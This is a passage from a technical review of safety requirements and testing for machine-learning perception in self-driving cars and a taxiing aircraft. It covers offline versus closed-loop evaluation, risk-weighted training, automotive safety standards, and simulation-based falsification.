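| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| At most 3% of five-frame sequences contain two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second, and met both requirements easily.

The paper's list of requirements allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but its results section uses a limit of 3%. The complete component meets the 3% limit but would fail the 1% limit.

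SMIRK met the limit on false detections only with the anomaly detector, which also made misses within 50 m about 18 times as common. Almost all the extra misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. Across all distances, the number of images in which SMIRK missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, while for the female figure it rose only from 74 to 87.

The published counts imply that SMIRK missed the worker in 8% to 9% of images within 50 m, which exceeds the 7% limit even though the average of 3.2% meets it. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for children, whom they considered the most difficult group. In operation, SMIRK never re-evaluates an object it has rejected, so after one mistaken rejection it would ignore the worker for the rest of the approach.

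The 93% accuracy figure came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false detections. Borg and colleagues then confirmed in a feasibility study and in system tests that the accuracy figure worked for SMIRK. They did not derive the limits from a tolerable accident rate. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but another developer can't tell from it whether 93% would be enough for a faster car.

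The count of false detections also includes images in which the model found the pedestrian but drew a box that overlapped the correct one by less than half. Braking would have been right in those cases. In simulations of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 approaches to a pedestrian but still hit the pedestrian in two of them, even though the recognition component had met all its requirements. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which barely slowed.

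### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the oldest of the relevant standards for road vehicles, covers faults but not functional insufficiencies. For each hazardous event, analysts rate severity, exposure and controllability, which is how easily someone could still prevent the harm. Together, these ratings determine either an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or the rating QM ("quality management"), which requires only ordinary quality control.

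ISO 21448 covers those. Its process, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, starts with the system requirements, followed by a risk analysis. If a risk is too high to accept, analysts look for triggering conditions and judge whether the system responds to them acceptably. If it does not, developers change the design. Testers then check the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

An uncommon triggering condition can still use up much of the risk allowance. Suppose heavy rain falls during 5% of driving, and the braking car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters in that rain. Those failures alone use up half of the allowance of one failure in 10,000 encounters. A wet road also lengthens the stopping distance, so the classifier no longer has five frames to find the pedestrian. Developers could add rainy images to the training data or make the car drive more slowly in rain.

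Developers could also exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, but the car would then have to recognise it. The National Academies warn that a system may rely on another learned component to determine whether it is within its domain, and that this component will make errors too.

ISO 21448 gives several principles for deciding how much risk is acceptable. One is that a new system should be at least as safe as the one it replaces. But the manufacturer has to turn the principle into a number and collect the evidence.

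ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary document that ISO can later develop into a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers should connect each safety requirement on the AI to requirements on the data, monitor the system in use, and approve it again after any change. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 together with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448.

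They derive example requirements for a model that determines whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. One requirement is at least 99% accuracy and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another is five results a second. At that rate, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in ten hours, so the limit on false classifications is far stricter than the accuracy limit unless the two count errors differently.

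Abbaspour and colleagues also mention a possible system target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the system would meet the target only if no more than one false classification in 1,000 led to an undesired event. They present the requirements as a proof of concept and give no evidence for such a ratio. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 would still need an argument like ISCaP to supply that evidence.

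UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. According to the National Academies, developers must support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning. The standard sets no performance threshold for a classifier, so developers must justify the one they choose.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance, which is not a regulation, calls for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers managed the data, training and testing well enough for the intended use. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have also worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). Even with evidence of a careful process, the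 designer has to work out the permitted error rate, as Pai did for the "no entry" signs.

### Components rated as not safety-relevant

Many parts of driver-assistance systems have the rating QM under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that some developers misread this rating as proof that a part cannot cause a hazard. In their example, a car is on a road that runs beside a motorway and resembles it. The perception system misidentifies the road as the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

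Under ISO 26262, they rate the severity of such an activation as 2 out of 3, exposure as 2 out of 4 and controllability as 2 out of 3, which gives QM, so the standard requires no special safety measures. ISO 21448, however, requires analysts to assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, so the same ratings call for further analysis.

The reasoning is sound. A QM rating concerns the risk from faults, and a model can mistake one road for another without any fault. The low exposure rating is also an average over all drivers, and someone who commutes on that road would meet the triggering condition twice a day. The controllability rating is doubtful too, since a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs longer to react. Raising it from 2 to 3 alone would change the QM rating to level A.

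The example provides little evidence about how large the risk is, though, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that it exceeds the acceptable level and do not measure it. ISO 21448 already requires the assessment they call for, so the paper corrects a misreading of the standards rather than finding a gap in them.

### Changes that make a requirement worthless

Retraining a classifier is easy to handle in ISCaP because testers only need to measure the new per-frame error rates, and the rest of the argument stays the same. Changes to other parts of the car are more dangerous because the classifier still passes its tests.

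Suppose an engineer changes the tracker in ISCaP's example to drop a vehicle after three missed frames instead of nine, so that phantom vehicles disappear sooner. Eight misses can then be dangerous, where previously it took 14. With the same detector, the chance of a dangerous approach in ordinary scenes rises from one in 87,000 to one in 34.

For the braking car, requiring three detections in a row instead of one cuts the permitted miss rate at 30 m from 16% to 0.01%. Raising the car's speed to 60 km/h would leave it unable to stop within 30 m even with a perfect classifier.

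A requirement can also limit the wrong quantity from the start. Uber's car in Tempe could have met a strict limit on undetected pedestrians and still hit the woman, because the danger came from changes in how the classifier labeled her.

Some of the calculation's inputs are little more than guesses, so the result may look more precise than it is, but the calculation shows which guesses matter. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the first table assumes, the permitted miss rate at 30 m falls only from 16% to 10% for a car that brakes on one detection. The confirmation rule changes the permitted rate by a factor of about 1,600. A limit borrowed from another project, such as SMIRK's 93%, depends on the same kinds of assumptions, but they are unstated.

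Developers can keep a requirement current by recording the speed, tracker settings and braking rule it depends on, and recalculating it whenever one of them changes. The National Academies also suggest having several teams derive the requirements independently, and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Disagreement could reveal an assumption that one team made without noticing.

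Review cannot verify every assumption. To estimate how well a system recognises unfamiliar objects, testers have to use examples they already know about. The National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether those examples resemble the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter.

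## What changes when the same model is tested inside the loop

A requirement on a classifier assumes that its errors on a fixed set of images predict what the car will do. Researchers have checked similar assumptions by testing one model in two ways. In isolated (or offline) testing, they score the model on recorded images, so its answers do not affect the images that follow. In closed-loop testing, they connect the model to a real or simulated car, so each answer changes what the camera records next.

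The main comparisons use models that predict a steering angle from a camera image, so they are regression models, not classifiers. They make the effect of the loop easy to see because the car steers directly by the predicted angle. A classifier's labels first pass through a tracker and a decision rule, which can hide an error or make it worse.

### Three steering models tested both ways

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested three public steering models, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, using a commercial driving simulator and 90 scenarios that varied the road, weather and surroundings.

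The isolated test compared each model's steering angles with those the simulator calculated from the shape of the road. A model failed a scenario if its average error was 2.5° or more. In the closed-loop test, the model steered the simulated car and failed if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane.

| Result, out of 90 scenarios | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
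| Passed both tests | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Failed only in the closed loop | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| Failed only in isolation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed both tests | 36 | 15 | 23 |

Isolated testing missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures, or about two-thirds. Of the 76 scenarios with a large isolated error, 74 also failed in the closed loop. The other two were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have strayed further if the road had been longer. They therefore conclude that large isolated errors always led to safety violations.

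This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the models drove badly in general. They failed 83% of all scenarios in the closed loop, so 76 random scenarios would have included about 63 failures. It is fairer to compare scenarios by the size of the isolated error. The car strayed in 97% of the scenarios with a large error and in 77% of those with a small one.

Ul Haq and colleagues explain the missed failures by small errors that add up. In one scenario, the model's error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of the lane. A rough calculation shows that this is plausible. If the front wheels point slightly to one side, the car follows a gentle curve, and its sideways drift is the distance squared times the angle (in radians), divided by twice the wheelbase. A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m travels 22.5 m in 2.7 s at 30 km/h. With the wheels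 1° off, it drifts

22.5² × 0.0175 / (2 × 2.7) = 1.6 m

The error has this effect only if it persists in one direction. If it alternated between left and right from one image to the next, the car would barely leave its line, even though the average size of the error would be the same.

The calculation also suggests that the 2.5° limit was too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it because they calculated that such an error would take the car a metre off course in 2.7 s. That holds for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course, but a car whose front wheels are 2.5° off keeps turning and drifts about 4 m in that time. A stricter limit would have caught more of the failures. Ul Haq and colleagues say that halving the limit would not change their conclusions, but half the limit still allows a drift of 2 m.

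They also looked for conditions in which the isolated test alone would be enough, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule predicted that the two tests would agree for Chauffeur on straight roads beside a pavement, and it was right 71% of the time. The rules for the other models involved different features, such as rain and buildings for Komanda, so an engineer could not have relied on one model's rule for another.

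### A replication that found the missing errors

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison with their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur and reached a different conclusion. Each model drove a simulated car and a small radio-controlled car around a track, and the real track was 11 m long and printed on a mat. The researchers added disturbances such as fog, blur and noise to the camera images to make the models fail.

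They objected mainly that the earlier study averaged the error over a whole scenario. Suppose a model steers perfectly for 27 s and is then wrong by 10° for 3 s, which takes the car off the road. Its average error is only 1°, so it passes an isolated test with a limit of 2.5°.

Stocco and colleagues therefore scored only the 63 images from the last three seconds before the car left the road. Nobody had recorded a correct steering angle for these images, so for each one the researchers found the most similar training image and used the angle a human driver had chosen there. For each model, they compared 18 failures with 18 stretches of normal driving.

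| How they scored the model | Failures missed, Autumn | Failures missed, Chauffeur | False alarms, Autumn | False alarms, Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, simulator | 11 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Last three seconds, simulator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last three seconds, small car | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(For Chauffeur on the small car, one entry in their table implies two missed failures, but their text and the table's totals imply none.)

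In the simulator, missed failures fell from 20 out of 36 to 2. Averaging over the whole run had hidden most of the errors, and it probably also caused at least some of the disagreements Ul Haq and colleagues reported.

Stocco and colleagues' method depends on a closed-loop run, although they take their results as strong support for isolated testing. The images from the last three seconds before a failure exist only because the model had steered the car towards the edge of the road. The researchers knew which three seconds to score because they knew when the car had failed. A tester who has only a recording of good driving lacks both the images and the time of the failure. The normal stretches are also limited evidence, since all 18 for each model and car came from a single lap.

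The two studies are therefore compatible. A tester can see a model's errors image by image if they have the images that cause them and don't hide the errors in an average, but a dataset recorded in advance may not contain those images.

### Which isolated scores predict good driving

An isolated test can still be useful if a better score usually means better driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how closely isolated test scores are related to driving performance. They trained 45 steering models that differed in design, training method and amount of data, and tested them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at several stages of training. Each closed-loop test scored the car on the share of 25 trips through a town that it completed. The models controlled only the steering, while an automated expert controlled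 the speed.

The table shows how strongly several isolated scores correlated with success in an unfamiliar town in the rain. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. (Codevilla and colleagues give the values without their sign.)

| Isolated score | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Average squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| The same, on recordings with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
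| The same, with two side cameras added | 0.77 |
| Average absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of wrong categories (left, straight or right), front camera | 0.65 |

The standard score, in the first row, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success (the square of 0.39). Adding the side cameras raises this to about 59%. The side cameras and the recordings with disturbed steering both supply some of the images that a recording of good driving lacks. The side cameras point 30° left and right, so their images resemble what the front camera would record if the car had turned away from its lane. The recordings with disturbed steering show the car off its usual path and recovering.

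The metric in the last row is the closest to a classifier test, because it counts an error only when the model chooses the wrong one of three directions. It predicts success better than squared error does, probably because small deviations from the expert's steering often don't matter.

Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up the errors over successive images, which should have detected a persistent drift to one side. To their surprise, this did not improve the correlation, so accumulated errors may explain only part of the difference between the two kinds of test.

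The correlations probably understate how well isolated scores separate good models from bad ones. Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the results with the worst isolated scores, and correlations usually shrink when the remaining models are more alike. But developers choosing between two promising models are also comparing similar models. In 12 comparisons, the model with the lowest squared error drove best only six times. The model whose steering was least often wrong by more than 10% of the correct angle drove best ten times.

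Two of the models had similar errors when tested in isolation but drove very differently. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second model's recorded predictions included a brief, large error in a bend, which had little effect on its average error.

Codevilla and colleagues also examined classifiers that other researchers had trained on real dashcam videos to choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 83.3%. The classifiers were almost equal on straight roads, but in turns their accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 50.7%, a much larger difference than the overall figures suggest. Codevilla's team could not test these classifiers in a closed loop, so the study does not show which would have driven best.

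Seven years later, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported that it was still unclear whether the usual isolated tests adequately reflect performance on the road, and that few studies had examined the question outside simple settings. The paper proposes a score that developers can calculate from recordings without detailed information about the surrounding traffic.

### Large errors that change little

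Isolated testing can also exaggerate a problem. The small car in Stocco and colleagues' experiment stayed safely on the track through the nine stretches where the isolated test produced false alarms. In one, the human driver had steered at about 10° through a bend and the model's output was about 16°. In another, the model began to turn a few images earlier than the human had. The test counted both differences as large errors.

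A classifier's errors can disappear because the tracker keeps earlier labels. This matters when someone tries to deceive the classifier, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a stop sign. Researchers often measure such an attack by the share of images in which the classifier fails to recognise the sign, but the effect on the car depends on what the tracker does with those failures.

A tracker like the one in the earlier stopped-car example drops a confirmed sign only after nine misses in a row. If the sign is already confirmed, the car approaches for five seconds (50 frames), and misses are independent between frames, a pattern that causes a miss in 60% of frames makes the tracker drop the sign in about 17% of approaches. A pattern that causes a miss in 90% of frames does so in 99%. Both patterns fool the classifier most of the time, but only the second usually makes the tracker drop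 the sign. Even then, the tracker may find the sign again before the car reaches it.

These figures are illustrative, and they probably make the tracker look better than it is. A pattern is likely to work better from some distances and angles than from others, so missed detections would come in runs. Memory also helps only after the tracker has confirmed the sign, which the pattern may prevent from the start. The same memory prolongs false detections, because a tracker that has wrongly confirmed a stop sign keeps it for up to nine more frames, or almost a second. An attack's success rate on single images can therefore overstate or understate its effect on a car.

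### Scoring an error by how much it changes the plan

Closed-loop tests are slow, so researchers have looked for scores that can be computed outside the loop but still reflect the rest of the system. Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed one for object detectors in 2020. They run the car's planner, the software that decides where to drive, once with the objects that are really there and once with the objects the detector reported. The score is the difference between the two plans, so an error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score.

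If the planner assigns a probability to each option, a standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all options of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is an option's probability in the plan based on the real objects, and *q* is its probability in the plan based on the reported ones. The divergence is zero when the plans are identical. The example below uses invented probabilities and only three options: drive on, slow down or brake hard.

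| Error | Plan from real objects (drive on / slow down / brake) | Plan from reported objects | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian in the car's path | 5% / 15% / 80% | 90% / 8% / 2% | 2.9 |
| Misses a man on the far pavement | 90% / 8% / 2% | 91% / 7% / 2% | 0.001 |
| Reports a pedestrian on an empty road | 90% / 8% / 2% | 5% / 15% / 80% | 2.5 |

A confusion matrix counts each of the first two errors as one missed pedestrian, but the divergence is thousands of times larger for the pedestrian in the car's path.

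But the score for the phantom pedestrian is almost as high, because the divergence measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm follows. Braking hard when the road ahead is empty usually hurts nobody unless another car is close behind. A developer comparing the two errors still needs to estimate the harm from each.

The score can also be misleading when the planner is flawed. A planner rule made Waymo's cars drive on past school buses they had apparently recognised. A perfect list of objects would have led to the same decision, so the divergence would have been close to zero. Cruise's software did not check whether other road users might hit each other. If its classifier had missed the Nissan in San Francisco, the plan might hardly have changed, and the error would have been scored as minor.

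### Training on the cost of each error

Corso and colleagues estimate how much harm an error is likely to cause, rather than comparing plans. Their risk function, *ρ*(*s*, *ε*), gives this estimate for error *ε* when the true situation is *s*. To calculate it, they assume that the controller acts on the wrong information, then follow the possible consequences over the next steps. The perception system may make further errors during those steps, so they also need a rough model of how often it fails in each situation.

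The function can average over all possible futures or only the worst ones. Suppose an error has ten equally likely consequences, nine with a penalty of 0 and one with a penalty of 150. The average penalty is 15, but the average over the worst tenth is 150. The second figure is a safer basis for design when the developers are unsure how the finished perception system will behave.

Too much caution also causes problems. In the pendulum experiment described earlier, the most pessimistic setting reduced the average time upright from 492 steps to 391. Corso and colleagues suggest that when the function reflects only the worst outcomes, the pendulum seems certain to fall from many positions whatever the perception system reports, so training does not favour accurate estimates there.

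The risk function enters the training in two ways. One is the penalty, which the developers add to the ordinary measure of error:

training loss = ordinary error + *λ* × *ρ*(*s*, *ε*)

The factor *λ* sets how much the risk counts. The other way is to choose the training images by how much an error would matter in each situation:

weight of a situation = risk with the worst error − risk with no error

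For the braking car at 50 km/h, this weight would be low when a pedestrian is 100 m ahead, because the car has plenty of time to detect her. If the weight accounts only for whether the car hits her, it would also be low at 10 m, because the car will hit her whether or not it detects her. It would be highest at about 23 to 24 m, where a single missed frame determines whether the car can stop in time. The developers would therefore collect more images of pedestrians at that distance.

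Corso and colleagues tested both methods on the simulated aircraft system mentioned earlier, which detects other aircraft with a camera and tells its own aircraft to climb or descend. They ran 1,000 encounters in which the two aircraft would come within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically of each other if neither took action. The table compares the number of near-collisions with the detector's scores in an isolated test on 1,000 images. Precision is the share of reported aircraft that were real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector found.

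| Training | Near-collisions, compared with ordinary training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 78% | 38% |
| Risk penalty | slightly fewer | 82% | 37% |
| Images chosen by risk | 33% fewer | 77% | 39% |
| Both | 37% fewer | 79% | 39% |

The detector trained with both methods caused over a third fewer near-collisions than the ordinary detector, although its recall was only one percentage point higher, within the margin of error. In an isolated test, the two would have looked about equally good. The detector trained with both methods was better at finding the aircraft that mattered, and in Corso and colleagues' example encounter, it found the other aircraft sooner and more often.

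Most of the improvement came from the choice of images, but selecting them by risk may not be the only reason they helped. The ordinary training images showed the other aircraft at random positions anywhere in the camera's view. The images chosen by risk used the same ranges of speed and direction as the test encounters. Some of the 33% could therefore come from training on images that resembled the test. A comparison with images drawn from typical encounters, without weighting by risk, would separate the two effects.

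Applying the method to a car would also require changes. Corso and colleagues counted only missed aircraft, because a false alarm in their system wastes time but does not raise the risk of a collision. A car that brakes for a phantom pedestrian can cause a collision, so its risk function would have to include false detections. The method also assumes that each estimate depends only on the current situation, which excludes perception systems that combine information over time, as most driving systems do with a tracker. Corso and colleagues present this assumption as a limitation and say that a system trained this way still needs separate safety testing.

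### Training on broken safety rules

Developers can also write rules for how the whole system should behave and train the detector using violations of those rules. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) connected an object detector to a simulated car in CARLA and scored the car's driving against four rules: avoid collisions, keep enough distance to stop, avoid unnecessary braking, and keep moving when the road is clear. For each rule, a formula gives a score of zero if the car obeys and a higher score the more seriously it breaks the rule.

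The researchers started with a detector that already worked on ordinary photographs. In each of 20 rounds, it guided the car through five ten-second drives of 100 steps each, and they then adjusted it according to a reward. They compared three rewards. One depended only on whether the detector located and labelled objects correctly, another only on the four rules, and the last on both. This training took place only in clear weather, but they tested the resulting detectors on a different map in both clear weather and fog.

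| Reward | Rule violations, clear | Rule violations, fog | Accuracy in the car's lane, clear / fog | Accuracy elsewhere, clear / fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 106 | 479 | 54% / 25% | 66% / 5% |
| Safety rules | 76 | 129 | 84% / 63% | 58% / 40% |
| Both | 102 | 164 | 78% / 69% | 68% / 60% |

Training on the rules made the detector much more accurate for objects ahead in the car's own lane, the only objects the rules cover. Violations fell most in fog. Fan and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs, so the smaller differences in clear weather could be due to chance.

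Fan and colleagues write their rules with a method that lets developers rank them, so that avoiding a collision takes priority over avoiding unnecessary braking. But they left out the ranking and added the four scores together. If speeds are in metres per second, a step in which the car hits something at 10 m/s adds 100 to the total. Driving 10 m too close to another vehicle for one second also adds 100, because there are ten simulator steps per second. Few people would consider these equally bad, and a ranking would prevent training from offsetting one against the other.

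Fan and colleagues also assume their car would follow all the rules if its detector were perfect. Their proof requires the set of objects ahead in the lane to stay the same from one step to the next, so it doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a van. The rules have a similar gap, since under them the woman in Tempe would have counted only after she entered the car's lane, when it was too late to stop within Uber's braking limits.

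### When the planner changes

All of these measures depend on a particular planner or controller, so they can go out of date when developers change it, just like the requirements in the previous section. For the braking car, six missed frames would count as harmless in a score calculated at 30 km/h, but they cause a collision at 50 km/h.

Updating the measure may be quick. For their aircraft system, Corso and colleagues calculated the costs in less than ten seconds and a new controller in less than a minute, but training the detector took about 11 hours each time. Both steps would probably take much longer for a car, whose surroundings are far harder to describe than two aircraft on straight paths.

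If a developer recalculates the score for a new planner but keeps the old detector, that detector has still been trained to neglect whatever the old planner ignored. In clear weather, Fan and colleagues' rule-trained detector was 58% accurate outside the car's lane, compared with 66% for the one trained on correct detections. An improved planner that watched the next lane for people about to step across would depend on the detector where training had rewarded accuracy least. The detector trained on both rewards reached 68% outside the lane, but it led to more rule violations under the current planner.

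## Searching simulated loops for failures

A closed-loop test shows how a classifier's errors affect a car, but only in the scenes the tester chooses, and most scenes are harmless. Thousands of tests with pedestrians in good light on an empty road may reveal no hazards. Falsification instead uses an algorithm to search a simulator for a scene in which the whole system breaks a stated safety requirement.

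### Scoring how close a run comes to failing

The tester first writes the requirement as a formula over time, in a notation called temporal logic. For the braking car, the formula could be

always (distance to the pedestrian > 0)

Temporal logic can also express requirements such as "the car stays stopped until the school bus has switched off its lights", a requirement that Waymo's cars broke.

Testers calculate a robustness score for each run, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. The closer the score is to zero, the narrower the margin. A formula that is only true or false would give the search little direction, because every run without a collision would get the same result. For "distance > 0", the score at any moment is the distance. "Always" takes the lowest score during the run, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower score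 of the two conditions it joins.

Suppose a pedestrian appears 30 m ahead of the braking car, and the classifier misses more frames as the light fades. With invented numbers of missed frames, four runs might give these scores:

| Time of day | Frames missed at the start | Robustness score (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 7.2 |
| 5 pm | 3 | 3.0 |
| 6 pm | 5 | 0.2 |
| 6.15 pm | 6 | −1.2 |

The optimiser simulates a scene, calculates its score, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next scene. It stops when a score drops below zero or the computing budget runs out. In an example that varies only the time of day, the car passes the test at noon, 5 pm and 6 pm, but its scores fall, so the optimiser tries later times. In the last run, the simulator lets the car drive through the pedestrian and records the distance beyond her as a negative score. A real search would vary several things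 at once, such as the weather and the pedestrian's speed and clothing.

The score doesn't always guide the search towards failures. If a formula combines a distance limit in metres with a braking limit in m/s², the choice of units can determine which limit the search tries to violate. The score also gives the optimiser no direction when a classifier misses only one unusual posture, because similar postures all score well within the safe range.

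### Searching only where the classifier matters

A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so no search can cover all possible images. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid most of them by first analysing the car without its real classifier:

1. Simulate the car with a perfect classifier over a range of speeds and distances. Any collision here comes from the rest of the system.
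2. Simulate it again with a classifier that is always wrong. Wherever the car is still safe, no classification error can cause a collision.
3. Keep only the situations in which the car is safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate images of those situations and find the ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
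5. Put the real classifier back and simulate the car with those images.

At 50 km/h, the braking car hits anyone who appears less than 22.8 m ahead even with a perfect classifier, so the search can ignore shorter distances. Testing an always-wrong classifier rules out no further distances, because this car has only a camera and would hit pedestrians at any distance. That test saves work only if the car has some protection that does not depend on the classifier.

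The simulated car in the paper has such protection. Its radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 m away, and it uses the classifier only beyond that. The obstacle is a stationary car. For the classifier, Dreossi and colleagues used AlexNet, a well-known neural network trained on ordinary photographs. They varied three things in the images: the obstacle's distance, its position across the road, and the brightness. After sampling 1,000 combinations, they found that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and recognised them better in either lane. They then simulated some of the errors that fell in the region of uncertainty:

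| Speed | Initial distance | Classifier | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 40 m | misses the obstacle | −24.60 |
| 43 km/h (27 mph) | 45 m | misses the obstacle | −23.86 |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 45 m | misses the obstacle | 7.67 |
| 45 km/h (28 mph) | 50 m | misses the obstacle | 9.93 |
| 43 km/h (27 mph) | 45 m | finds the obstacle, now to one side | 9.09 |

Moving the obstacle to one side, where AlexNet recognised it, prevented the collision at 43 km/h. The same kind of recognition error was harmless at 40 km/h from the same distance. The score drops abruptly from 7.67 at 40 km/h to −23.86 at 43 km/h, so the safe run alone would have given an optimiser little sign of danger nearby.

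The collisions probably depend on the simulated braking logic as well as on AlexNet. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 9 m to stop, so a radar that detects the obstacle 30 m away should leave plenty of room. An engineer might therefore do better to examine the braking logic before retraining the classifier.

Inception-v3, a newer network, missed one car less than 5 m away, but the error made no difference because the radar had already taken over at that distance. In a test of the classifier alone, the same error would have counted as a serious miss.

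In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows on a simulated road, and it classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They varied the cow's position and orientation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of images that the network got wrong. In most of the simulations with those images, the car hit the cow.

### Describing scenes as programs

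To search for dangerous scenes, engineers first have to define which scenes are possible. They often do this at several levels of detail, an approach that *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces to the PEGASUS research project. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". An abstract scenario states it in a formal notation. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a distance of 20 to 40 m, and a concrete scenario gives exact values that a simulator can run. RoadLogic starts from descriptions in the standard language OpenSCENARIO DSL and combines a logic solver with motion planning.

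Scenic is a programming language for the same purpose. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes. It might place a parked van at random along a street, put a pedestrian behind it, and choose the time of day. The tester can also add constraints, such as requiring the pedestrian to be hidden from the camera at first.

Scenic works with VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*. VerifAI draws scenes from the program, runs the simulator, calculates the robustness score and records the result in a table. It can choose scenes at random, spread them evenly over the possibilities, or use earlier scores to concentrate on dangerous ones. Engineers can look for patterns in the table, which may reveal more about the cause than a single failure would.

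### An aircraft that strayed from the centre line

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied both tools to the experimental Boeing system that Păsăreanu and colleagues later analysed. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. Like the steering models in the previous section, the network estimates quantities instead of choosing a category.

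Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. The test aircraft could start up to 8 m from the line and up to 30° off its direction, so the Berkeley researchers gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m. It then had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The researchers varied its starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing did not tell them which images it had used for training, so they could not target known gaps in the training data.

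The researchers found failures without an optimiser. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs. To find out why, they plotted the scores against each condition. Performance was poor in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also often veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crossed it and interrupted its markings.

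The system also performed poorly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and then moved across it. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the irregular results disappeared. This is much stronger evidence of a cause than the pattern in the scores, because only the shadows had changed.

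When the network's estimates were replaced with the true position and direction, equivalent to using a perfect classifier, the aircraft met the requirement in every run that had previously failed. The failures therefore came from the network's errors, not the steering controller.

The researchers next retrained the network with new simulated images, keeping the number of images the same:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
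|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images. Adding scenes near the intersection helped the aircraft stay on the runway there, but it still strayed several metres from the line. It also performed worse elsewhere than with the other two new image sets.

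In another experiment, the researchers enlarged the random training set by a fifth and continued training. Adding more random scenes raised the success rate from 82% to 85%, but adding only intersection scenes lowered it to 73%. A developer who adds each newly found failure to the training data can therefore make the system worse overall, and needs to repeat the whole search after retraining.

Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that failing 14% of runs is far too often for a safety-critical system, although Boeing's system was only a prototype. The improvement is also specific to the simulator, because the new training images and the test runs both came from it.

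### The most likely way to fail

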